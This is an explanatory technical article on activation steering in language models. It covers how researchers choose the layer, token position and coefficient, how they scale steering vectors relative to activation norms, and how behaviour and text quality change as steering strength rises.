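# Choosing the layer, token position and coefficient when steering language models

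## What is being chosen when a model is steered

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes between reading the input text and producing the next word. A researcher who wants a model to refuse more requests, or to flatter its user less, first finds a direction in those numbers associated with the behaviour. A few lines of code then add a vector in that direction during generation. Steering doesn't change the weights or the prompt, so it takes little compute and is easy to switch off.

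Steering a model requires choosing a direction, where to add the vector, and how large to make it. The vector can be added at any layer and token position. A vector that is too small leaves the output unchanged, and one that is too large produces broken sentences.

### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "weddings" with a space before it is a single token, while "Weddings" without the space is split into three. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, the largest version, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token.

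Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. This running vector, one for each token, is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any point, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a steering vector, so one added before layer 13 is still in the stream when layers 14 and 15 run.

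A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes a query, a key and a value; the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows across. In the models discussed here a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write out the whole layer, which in slightly shortened notation is

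$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h')).$$

LN is normalization, which rescales a copy of the vector to a roughly standard length before attention or the feed-forward network uses it, leaving the stream itself unchanged. Both therefore respond mainly to the vector's direction, and the effect of a steering vector depends on how large it is relative to what is already in the stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector once more and uses a matrix to turn it into a probability for every possible next token.

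Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in one pass. In decoding, it generates one token at a time, and each new token goes through all the layers before the next one is generated. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens at every step, the software stores their attention keys and values from every layer in the key-value cache.

Because of the cache, steering can keep affecting the output after the intervention ends. If code changes the activation at a prompt token during prefill, the keys and values computed from the changed vector go into the cache, and every later token can draw on them. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering can also persist through the generated text, because a changed activation changes the words the model produces, and those words become context for everything after them. Their experiments do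 not separate these two effects.

### The steering equation

Written for one layer $\ell$ and one token $t$, steering replaces

$$h_{\ell,t} \quad\text{by}\quad h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v, \qquad \ell \in L,\; t \in S.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. $L$ is the set of layers at which the code adds the vector, often just one, and $S$ is the set of tokens that receive it. The model runs as usual everywhere else. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the output away from the behaviour.

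*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary model whose residual stream holds one number per token instead of 1,600. The prompt is "I love dogs", preceded by the marker that opens every text. Just before layer 6, the four tokens have the values −10, 20, 35 and 5. A separate run on the word "wedding" gives −10 and 36 at the same layer. Adding these to the first two positions with a coefficient of 1 produces −20, 56, 35 and 5, and the model continues from these values. With a coefficient of 2, the first two values would be −30 and 92. Adding the pair at the last two positions with a coefficient of 1 would instead leave "I" unchanged and change "love" to 25 and "dogs" to 41.

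### Where the vector comes from

The activations for "wedding" contain a good deal besides weddings, so most methods subtract something. The commonest recipe is the difference-of-means vector. The researcher collects a set $P$ of examples that show the behaviour and a set $N$ that do not, runs the model on all of them, records an activation $h_j$ for each, and computes

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P} h_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N} h_j .$$

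Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; usually cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) made the sets as similar as they could. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. "Yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and "no" as the opposite. They took the activation at the position of the answer letter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead used 500 generated free-text passages that showed a trait and 500 that did not, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each passage.

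A steering vector can be extracted at one layer and token position and added at others. Panickssery and colleagues extracted vectors at a single answer letter and added them at every token of the reply. They also took a vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

A steering vector extracted at one layer can lose some or most of its effect when added at another. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at three depths of GPT-2-XL and added each version at layer 20. The version from the raw embeddings had at most a very small effect. The version from just before layer 2 made some completions noticeably angrier but left others friendly, and only the version from layer 20 had the full effect. In their main experiments,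 both groups extracted and added vectors at the same layer, so one layer number described both operations.

### The first conventions

Turner and colleagues built each steering vector from a single pair of short prompts and aligned it with the start of the user's prompt. They added it directly to only the first few tokens, and it affected all later tokens through attention. They used this alignment throughout their main experiments. Adding the vector further along the prompt had steered more strongly, but changing the last token reliably broke the syntax. They chose the layer and coefficient with a simple grid search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20.

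Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs and added the result at every token after the prompt. They used the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. To choose the layer, they tried every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1. They then varied the multiplier at the best layer, keeping the range narrow because larger values made the free text worse.

| Source | Model | Vector | Layer | Coefficient | Tokens steered |
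|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, 48 layers | "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | first tokens of the prompt |
| | | "Anger" minus "Calm" | 20 | 10 | same |
| | | a 9/11 conspiracy claim minus blank text | 23 | 1 | same |
| | | Eiffel Tower in Rome minus Eiffel Tower in France | 24 | 10 | same |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, 32 layers | seven behaviours, among them sycophancy and refusal | 13 | ±1, and ±2 in a free-text example | every token after the prompt |
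| | Llama 2 13B Chat, 40 layers | the same behaviours | usually 14 or 15 is best | ±1 | same |

The coefficients in this table are not on the same scale. Turner and colleagues multiplied the raw difference between two prompts' activations, while Panickssery and colleagues first rescaled the vectors for their seven behaviours to the same length. A coefficient of 10 in one paper is therefore not necessarily a larger intervention than a coefficient of 1 in the other.

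### What counts as a good setting

The target score measures how strongly the output shows the intended behaviour, and it can take several forms. Panickssery and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. In the 13B model, steering at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1 raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, a multiplier of −1 lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56, but a multiplier of 1 also lowered it slightly, to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it.

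They also had GPT-4 rate how strongly free-text answers showed the behaviour. In the 7B model, the refusal vector changed the multiple-choice answers, but the free-text rating stayed at 4.6 whether they added the vector, subtracted it or left it out. A setting chosen using multiple-choice questions may therefore have little effect in conversation.

Coherence is a rating of whether the output is fluent and makes sense. Some researchers get this rating from a judge model, while others use perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a separate language model. Turner and colleagues used perplexity when they steered OPT, an older Meta model, to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. The share of positive continuations rose from 0.445 to 0.564, but perplexity also rose from 9.4 to 21, so the first result alone makes the intervention look much better than it was.

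Steered text can also read well but be wrong more often, so researchers test retained capability separately, usually with a benchmark of factual or reasoning questions. Panickssery and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with the answer options reduced to two per question, and concluded that steering had no significant effect. The average probability on the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, and most vectors changed it by no more than a few hundredths, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57. Guessing between two options gives 0.5, so subtracting that vector removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

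In practice, researchers set a minimum quality score and choose the settings that give the highest target score while meeting it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) accepts only settings with an average coherence score of at least 75. Zhu and Zhu required a steered model to keep at least 80% of its unsteered score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

### Why the choices depend on one another

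Choosing the best layer first, then the best tokens, then the best coefficient is unreliable because a coefficient's effect depends on the layer. Activation vectors differ in length from layer to layer, generally growing with depth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. A sweep that holds the coefficient constant will therefore favour the layers that suit it. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they used a constant multiplier when searching for the best layer, and that a different multiplier at each layer might have changed the ranking.

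The usable coefficient depends just as much on which tokens are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses experiments to set a separate maximum coefficient for each of four choices of tokens, because the output became unstable at very different strengths.

| Tokens steered | Maximum coefficient, Gemma | Maximum coefficient, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
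| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A coefficient of 20 would be modest on the last prompt token and far over the limit on the whole prompt. Part of the reason is that each steered token contributes to what later tokens receive through attention. Zhu and Zhu work this out for a single attention head. Suppose the code adds the vector with a weak coefficient $\lambda$ at every token in a set $S$. To get roughly the same output from the head by steering only token $j$, the coefficient has to be

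$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ before steering. If attention fell equally on 128 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 on all of them would correspond to 12.8 on one. The formula holds the rest of the model fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not use it to pick the coefficient that controls behaviour best. Nor does counting tokens explain the whole table, since a full reply tolerates the same maximum as a single prompt token.

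Sometimes no coefficient can make up for a badly chosen layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports layers at which the model's outputs failed a fluency filter at every coefficient tried. This happened most often in the paper's last-token setting, where a Llama model had eight such layers for one behaviour, a preference for immediate reward.

Searching every combination takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), has 80 layers. Testing seven coefficients at each layer with each of the four token options in the table above would mean generating and scoring text for 2,240 settings. A new model needs its own sweep because the best layers differ between architectures. Researchers therefore test fewer settings but still choose the layer and coefficient together. *On the Limits of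 Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tries five coefficients at each of two promising layers, keeps the best pair, and then refines the coefficient in steps of 0.1. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) likewise treats layer and coefficient as one optimisation problem with a limited number of trials.

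## Expressing strength relative to activation size

To tell how strong an intervention is, a researcher needs two lengths besides the coefficient: that of the steering vector and that of the activation it is added to. A vector's length, also called its norm and written $\lVert v\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative strength is

$$c=\frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

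Suppose the added vector $\alpha v$ has a norm of 40. Where the activation has a norm of 50, the ratio $c$ is 0.8, and the added vector is nearly as large as the activation itself. Where the activation has a norm of 200, the same coefficient $\alpha$ gives a $c$ of 0.2.

The lengths of the steering vector and the activation both vary a good deal. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured them in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The unscaled difference-of-means vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activation, and the ratio did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Relative to the activation, a coefficient of 1 was therefore more than twice as strong in one model as in another.

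This mismatch helped to produce the false result that steerability emerges with scale. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, towards concepts such as Paris. When they used a raw vector with a fixed coefficient and a fixed relative depth, the probability of a target token rose more in each larger model. The trend disappeared when they rescaled the vectors or chose the layer and strength separately for each model. There was also no significant trend under a stricter score, even with raw coefficients, so raw units were only part of the problem.

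### Norms across layers

In most transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth because each layer adds its output to the stream. If those outputs were equally long and unrelated, they would be roughly perpendicular, so their squared lengths would add up and the norm after $n$ additions would grow as $\sqrt n$. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception, a model that divides the stream by $\sqrt n$ to keep its norm roughly constant.

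The norm of GPT-2-XL's residual stream grows faster than $\sqrt n$. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that it rises by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. This is a 4.9-fold increase, where $\sqrt n$ growth would give 2.9. Later layers must therefore be writing longer vectors, and the measured outputs of attention and the feed-forward network do lengthen with depth. Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that a layer reads only a normalized copy of the stream, so it can't easily write a vector of the right size to cancel earlier content, but it can overshadow that content with a larger vector. They also found norms that fall with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI, which is a good reason to measure a new model's norm at each layer instead of assuming how it changes.

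The norm of the residual stream grows across layers, so a steering vector of fixed length becomes smaller relative to it. If later layers left the vector unchanged, one added at layer 5 of GPT-2-XL with $c=0.5$ would have about a tenth of the residual stream's norm at layer 41.

Norms can also change sharply between neighbouring layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. For each of 100 features, they tried the same coefficients, from 0 to 20, at every layer and looked for the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. 73 features reached that threshold at layer 22. At layer 24, so much of the output became incoherent that they excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute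 the collapse to the activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force.

That force is an absolute length, and a greater length here does not mean a larger relative strength. If the code multiplied each coefficient by the layer's norm, as the explanation implies, then the added vector was 2.5 times as long at layer 24, but $c$ was the same at both layers. The paper's steering equation does not multiply by the norm. If the code followed that equation, the added vector had the same length at both layers, and $c$ was 2.5 times smaller at layer 24. The paper shows that a fixed grid can fail at a late layer, but the norms it reports do not explain why the text broke down there.

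### Norms across tokens

Activation norms also vary between tokens at the same layer. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this variation in seven models at 75% of their depth, on ten kinds of text ranging from news to computer code. The table gives the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean.

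| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the activation at the last prompt token has a similar norm across prompts. The norm varies far more in Gemma, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to its different placement of normalization. Gemma's variation also depends heavily on the text, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

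The enormous values in the middle column come mostly from the first token of the prompt. In many models, a few entries of this token's activation grow to extreme values. The token also often acts as an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads put much of their weight on it regardless of its meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these extreme values appear and disappear. One or two early feed-forward networks add them to the residual stream, the residual connection carries them through the middle of the model, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the values jump in layer 2 and are cancelled in layer 31.

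The size of the outlier depends on the architecture. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 and is typically close to ten times that of other tokens, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in other models it can be hundreds or thousands of times that of other tokens. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest single entry in Pythia-410M, a small research model, was 17,536 in the standard version and 378 in a version with gated attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in Gemma 7B, where all tokens start with high norms and the model then shrinks every norm except the first token's.

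One such token can greatly inflate a layer's average norm. Take a prompt of 100 tokens in which 99 have a norm of 50 and the first has a norm of 10,000. The average is about 150. Scaling a steering vector to $c=0.5$ of this average gives it a length of 75, which is 1.5 times the norm of an ordinary token. With a prompt of 20 tokens, the average would be about 548 and the vector would be 5.5 times the ordinary norm, so the error also depends on the length of the calibration prompts. A plot of the average norm by layer would show a false plateau, rising where the early layers write the outlier and dropping where the late layers cancel it. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages. Taking the median norm also works, and it protects against occasional outliers at other positions.

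### What a relative strength does to an activation

The effect of $c$ is easiest to work out when the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation. By Pythagoras, the new activation has length $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+c^2}$, and it has turned away from the old one by an angle of $\arctan c$. Attention and the feed-forward network then read a normalized copy. Sun and colleagues write the version of normalization used in Llama models, without its learned scale, as

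$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. Dividing by the new, larger norm shrinks the original content to $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ of its former size and leaves the steering vector with a share of $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$.

| Relative strength $c$ | Angle turned | Original content after normalization | Steering vector after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
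| 0.2 | 11° | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 39° | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |

At low strength, the steering vector removes little of the original signal. The layer loses 2% of it at $c=0.2$. Near $c=1$, each further increase removes far more of the original and adds less of the new direction. The angle approaches 90° but never reaches it, so doubling the coefficient at high strength doesn't double the intervention.

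Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a steering vector is not always unrelated to the activation. Text that already shows the behaviour may have activations that point partly along the vector. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the activation turns by an angle $\varphi$ given by

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{c\,\sin\theta}{1+c\,\cos\theta}.$$

At $c=0.5$, an activation that starts 60° from the steering vector turns by 19°, and one that starts 120° away turns by 30°. The same relative strength therefore has less effect on a token whose activation already points partly along the steering vector.

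### Conventions for scaling the vector

Researchers scale steering vectors in several ways, and the reported coefficient means something different in each. In the table, $\hat v=v/\lVert v\rVert$ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, $m_\ell$ is the average of the activation norms at layer $\ell$, and $\bar h_\ell$ is the average activation at that layer.

| Convention | Activation after steering | What it holds constant |
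|---|---|---|
| Raw difference vector | $h+\alpha v$ | the shift, as a multiple of the gap between the two example sets |
| Unit vector times the layer's average norm | $h+c\,m_\ell\,\hat v$ | the typical relative strength from layer to layer and model to model |
| Unit vector times each token's own norm | $h+c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$ | the relative strength at every token |
| Vector rescaled to the mean activation | $h+\alpha\,\lVert\bar h_\ell\rVert\,\hat v$ | the length of the vectors for different behaviours at one layer |
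| Addition, then the original norm restored | $\lVert h\rVert\,\dfrac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}$ | the length of the activation |

For the raw difference vector, $\alpha=1$ is a natural reference point because it moves the average activation of the examples without the behaviour exactly onto the average of those with it. But the vector's length depends on the layer, the model and how different the examples are. To reuse a raw coefficient from another paper, a researcher needs to know the lengths of both the vector and the activations.

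Wu and colleagues scaled the steering vector by the layer's average norm, $m_\ell$, so every token receives the same vector. If the intended relative strength is $c$, a token with activation $h$ is steered at a relative strength of $c\,m_\ell/\lVert h\rVert$. For the last prompt token in the Llama and Qwen models, this is usually within about 10% of $c$. In Gemma-2-9B, a token whose norm is one standard deviation below average gets about 2.1 times the intended strength, and a token one standard deviation above average gets about 0.65 times.

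*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the steering vector by each token's own norm, which removes this variation but works badly on outliers. If the first token has a norm of 10,000, $c=0.5$ adds a vector of length 5,000. When the late layers cancel the extreme values, the steering vector may remain as by far the largest component of that token's residual stream. A vector of fixed length 25 would barely have changed the direction of the token's activation. The simplest remedy is not to steer the first token.

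*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses the fourth convention in steering models that reason step by step to backtrack more or less often. It scales every vector to the length of the mean activation at its layer, which is usually shorter than the mean length of the activations. For example, two activations of length 100 at right angles have a mean of length 71 because they partly cancel, so a coefficient of 1 would give a relative strength of 0.71 at each of them. The more the activations at a layer differ in direction, the further the true strength falls below the nominal one. The convention therefore suits comparisons between behaviours at one layer better than comparisons between layers.

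### Angle and length as separate settings

Restoring the original norm after the addition may be a safeguard, since it keeps the activation at a length typical for the model. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by separating the addition's effect on the activation's direction from its effect on length. They built difference-of-means vectors from 256 pairs of examples for each of four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and steered all seven models at 75% depth.

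They first checked where the information about these concepts lies by training simple classifiers on the raw activation, its direction alone, or its norm alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film-review sentiment, accuracy was 92.5% with the raw activation, 92.4% with the direction and 53.4% with the norm, where chance is about 50%. The pattern was the same for the other models and datasets, even for Gemma, where norms vary most.

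To control direction exactly, they chose a separate coefficient for each token so that the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the steering vector reached a target $\gamma$. If the cosine before steering is $\kappa$, the coefficient for a unit vector is

$$\alpha=\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-\kappa\right).$$

For a perpendicular vector, $\kappa$ is zero and the expression in brackets is the relative strength. The four targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 then correspond to $c$ values of about 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98.

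At these matched angles, Aparin and Gaintseva compared keeping the extra length with restoring the original norm. At low targets, the two gave similar results. At high targets, restoring the norm led to much higher perplexity and lower MMLU scores. They then fixed the angle and multiplied the restored norm by a factor $\beta$ between 0.9 and 1.2. At $\gamma=0.7$, raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the intended behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of one another. The best $\beta$ may be higher, since 1.2 was the largest they tried and plain addition at that angle would lengthen a perpendicular activation by a factor of 1.4.

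They suggest that a longer activation has more room for the information that keeps text fluent. Another reason is that restoring the norm shrinks the original content and gives later layers more influence over the direction of the residual stream. The next block reads the same normalized vector whether or not the code restores the norm, but its output is added to a stream of a different length. Suppose an activation and a perpendicular steering vector both have length 100, and the next block writes a vector of length 10 perpendicular to their sum. The block's output turns the stream by 4.0° without restoration, when the stream has length 141, and by 5.7° after restoration to length 100.

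In another of the paper's comparisons, which used one fixed coefficient for all tokens, restoring the norm made little difference to behaviour or perplexity, even though it again changed only the activation's length. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the earlier result. A fixed coefficient barely rotates an outlier token's activation, while a fixed target angle rotates it as far as any other, so the damage from restoring the norm may come largely from a few unusual tokens. Whatever the explanation, restoring the norm did not make plain addition reliably safer.

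### Whether normalization removes the need for tuning

The best value of $c$ can differ between models even when strength is expressed relative to activation size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which states that its version of $c$ has the same meaning at every layer and in every model, tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three models of 8 to 9 billion weights. Its appendix shows that the best value for difference-of-means vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 0.7 in Llama, 0.6 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma. The best value for each model was the same on both halves of the data, so the differences between models are probably not just noise.

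The best strength also varied within a single model. For difference-of-means vectors in Llama, it ranged from 0.1 to 1 across 50 concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. Some of this spread may come from vectors that don't express their concept at any strength, because the choice between strengths is then close to arbitrary. This could explain some of the 16 concepts for which the selected strength was 0.1. The paper's own method, which filters out variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, gave a narrower spread, with 37 of the 50 concepts doing best between 0.5 and 0.7. The others still ranged from 0 for punctuation marks to 0.9 for references to accountability.

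Part of the reason is that $c$ measures the whole length of the vector, including parts unrelated to the behaviour, so two vectors with the same $c$ can contain very different amounts of the intended signal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* demonstrates this with a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The cosine between the resulting unfiltered vector and the topic direction was 0.85. Only about 0.53 of such a vector's length is outside the topic direction, so steering at $c=0.6$ pushes the model by about 0.5 towards the topic and 0.3 in all other directions combined. The steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. After filtering, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was only 12% lower.

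Even a clean vector may not have the same effect everywhere, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the strength with the largest effect still differed between models after normalization. They also tried a single setting, $c=1$ at two thirds of the depth, in the five Qwen3 models. A concept passed their test if its vector favoured the right words, the vector for a contrasting concept reversed the effect, and random vectors did neither. The share of concepts that passed ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across the models. When they chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested on others, the share ranged from 0.71 to 1. They attribute most of the improvement to a better layer and a smaller part to strength, and they caution that equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal functional effect.

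Normalization makes the search smaller. A reasonable raw coefficient might be 1 in one model and 80 in another, so each new model needs a wide sweep to find the useful values. With relative strength, the same eleven values between 0 and 1 were enough for three model families and 50 concepts. For a clean vector, 0.5 to 0.7 is a reasonable place to start.

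## How behaviour and quality change as the coefficient rises

Once steering strength is measured on a comparable scale, a researcher can raise the coefficient in steps and score the output at each one. Plotting the scores against the coefficient gives a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the curve's shape for a very simple language model and then tested the results on eleven real ones.

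### A language model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping groups of tokens, each standing for one concept, such as lowercase, capital or Greek letters. In their setup, each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one group. A token $z$ has probability $a_z$ of coming next after a context from its own group, and a smaller probability $b_z$ after any other context. For example, a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

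The model has no attention or layers. It stores one freely adjustable vector for each context, and a matrix turns that vector into logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its training data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

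Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the context's vector, where $v$ is the difference-of-means vector. Because a matrix acts linearly, each logit changes in proportion to $\alpha$. In a perfectly trained model the logits are log probabilities plus a constant, so the change per unit of $\alpha$ is

$$M(z)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(z\mid c_i)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\log p(z\mid c_i),$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the contexts with and without the target concept. This number, which the paper calls the token's log-odds, is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The steered probability is

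$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

### Why most tokens rise, peak and fall

As $\alpha$ rises, each token's weight grows or shrinks at its own exponential rate. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so a token gains only if its rate is above the average. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z)=p_\alpha(z)\,\bigl(M(z)-\bar M_\alpha\bigr),$$

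where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average increases with $\alpha$, because tokens with a high $M$ take up more and more of the probability. (Its rate of increase is the variance of $M$, which can't be negative.) A token's probability therefore rises while its $M$ is above the average, peaks when the average catches up, and falls from then on. The exceptions are the token with the highest $M$, which keeps rising, and the token with the lowest, which falls throughout.

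For example, suppose the next word can be "ecstatic", "happy" or "okay", with logits of −4, −1 and 1, and that a vector for joy raises these logits by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "okay" | Both joy words | Average $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
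| 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.87 |

As the coefficient rises, "happy" at first becomes more likely and "okay" less likely. The probability of "happy" peaks at a coefficient of 2.5, where the average growth rate reaches 1, the growth rate of "happy" itself. Above 2.5, "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic", even though both words express joy.

Off-target tokens have an $M$ of zero or below, so the rising average passes their $M$ before that of any target token, and their probabilities peak earlier. If a token's $M$ is below the average even without steering, its probability peaks at a negative coefficient, and positive steering only lowers it. Over some range of coefficients, off-target tokens therefore lose probability while several target tokens still gain it. Beyond that range, the distribution narrows to very few tokens. The positions of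 the peaks depend on the unsteered probabilities, which vary with context, so no single coefficient is ideal for every prompt.

### The target concept as a whole

When target tokens displace one another, their combined probability does not fall. Call this combined probability $F$. Its log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F}{1-F}=\bar M_{\text{target}}-\bar M_{\text{other}},$$

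the average $M$ of the target tokens minus the average $M$ of the rest. The difference is always positive, so the concept becomes steadily more likely. If the difference were constant, $F$ would follow an exact sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and levels off near 1. In practice it varies, which stretches the curve. In the three-word example it grows from 1.05 at $\alpha=0$ to 1.88 at $\alpha=5$.

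As the coefficient rises, a concept whose tokens all have a lower $M$ than the rest of the vocabulary becomes steadily less likely. Other off-target concepts can become more likely at first. According to the paper's commentary, some of these return to their unsteered probability at large coefficients, but the paper's formula gives a limit of zero.

### The cost to ordinary text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the damage by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next in a body of text. Lower is better. Near $\alpha=0$ the increase is

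$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)=\frac12\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathrm{Var}_c\bigl(M(Z)\bigr)\,\alpha^2+o(\alpha^2),$$

where $\pi_c$ is how often context $c$ occurs, $\mathrm{Var}_c$ is the variance of $M$ over the possible next tokens $Z$ in that context, and $o(\alpha^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible when $\alpha$ is small. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach on its training data. A small push in either direction therefore costs very little, although any push costs something on average. This doesn't rule out an improvement on a particular task.

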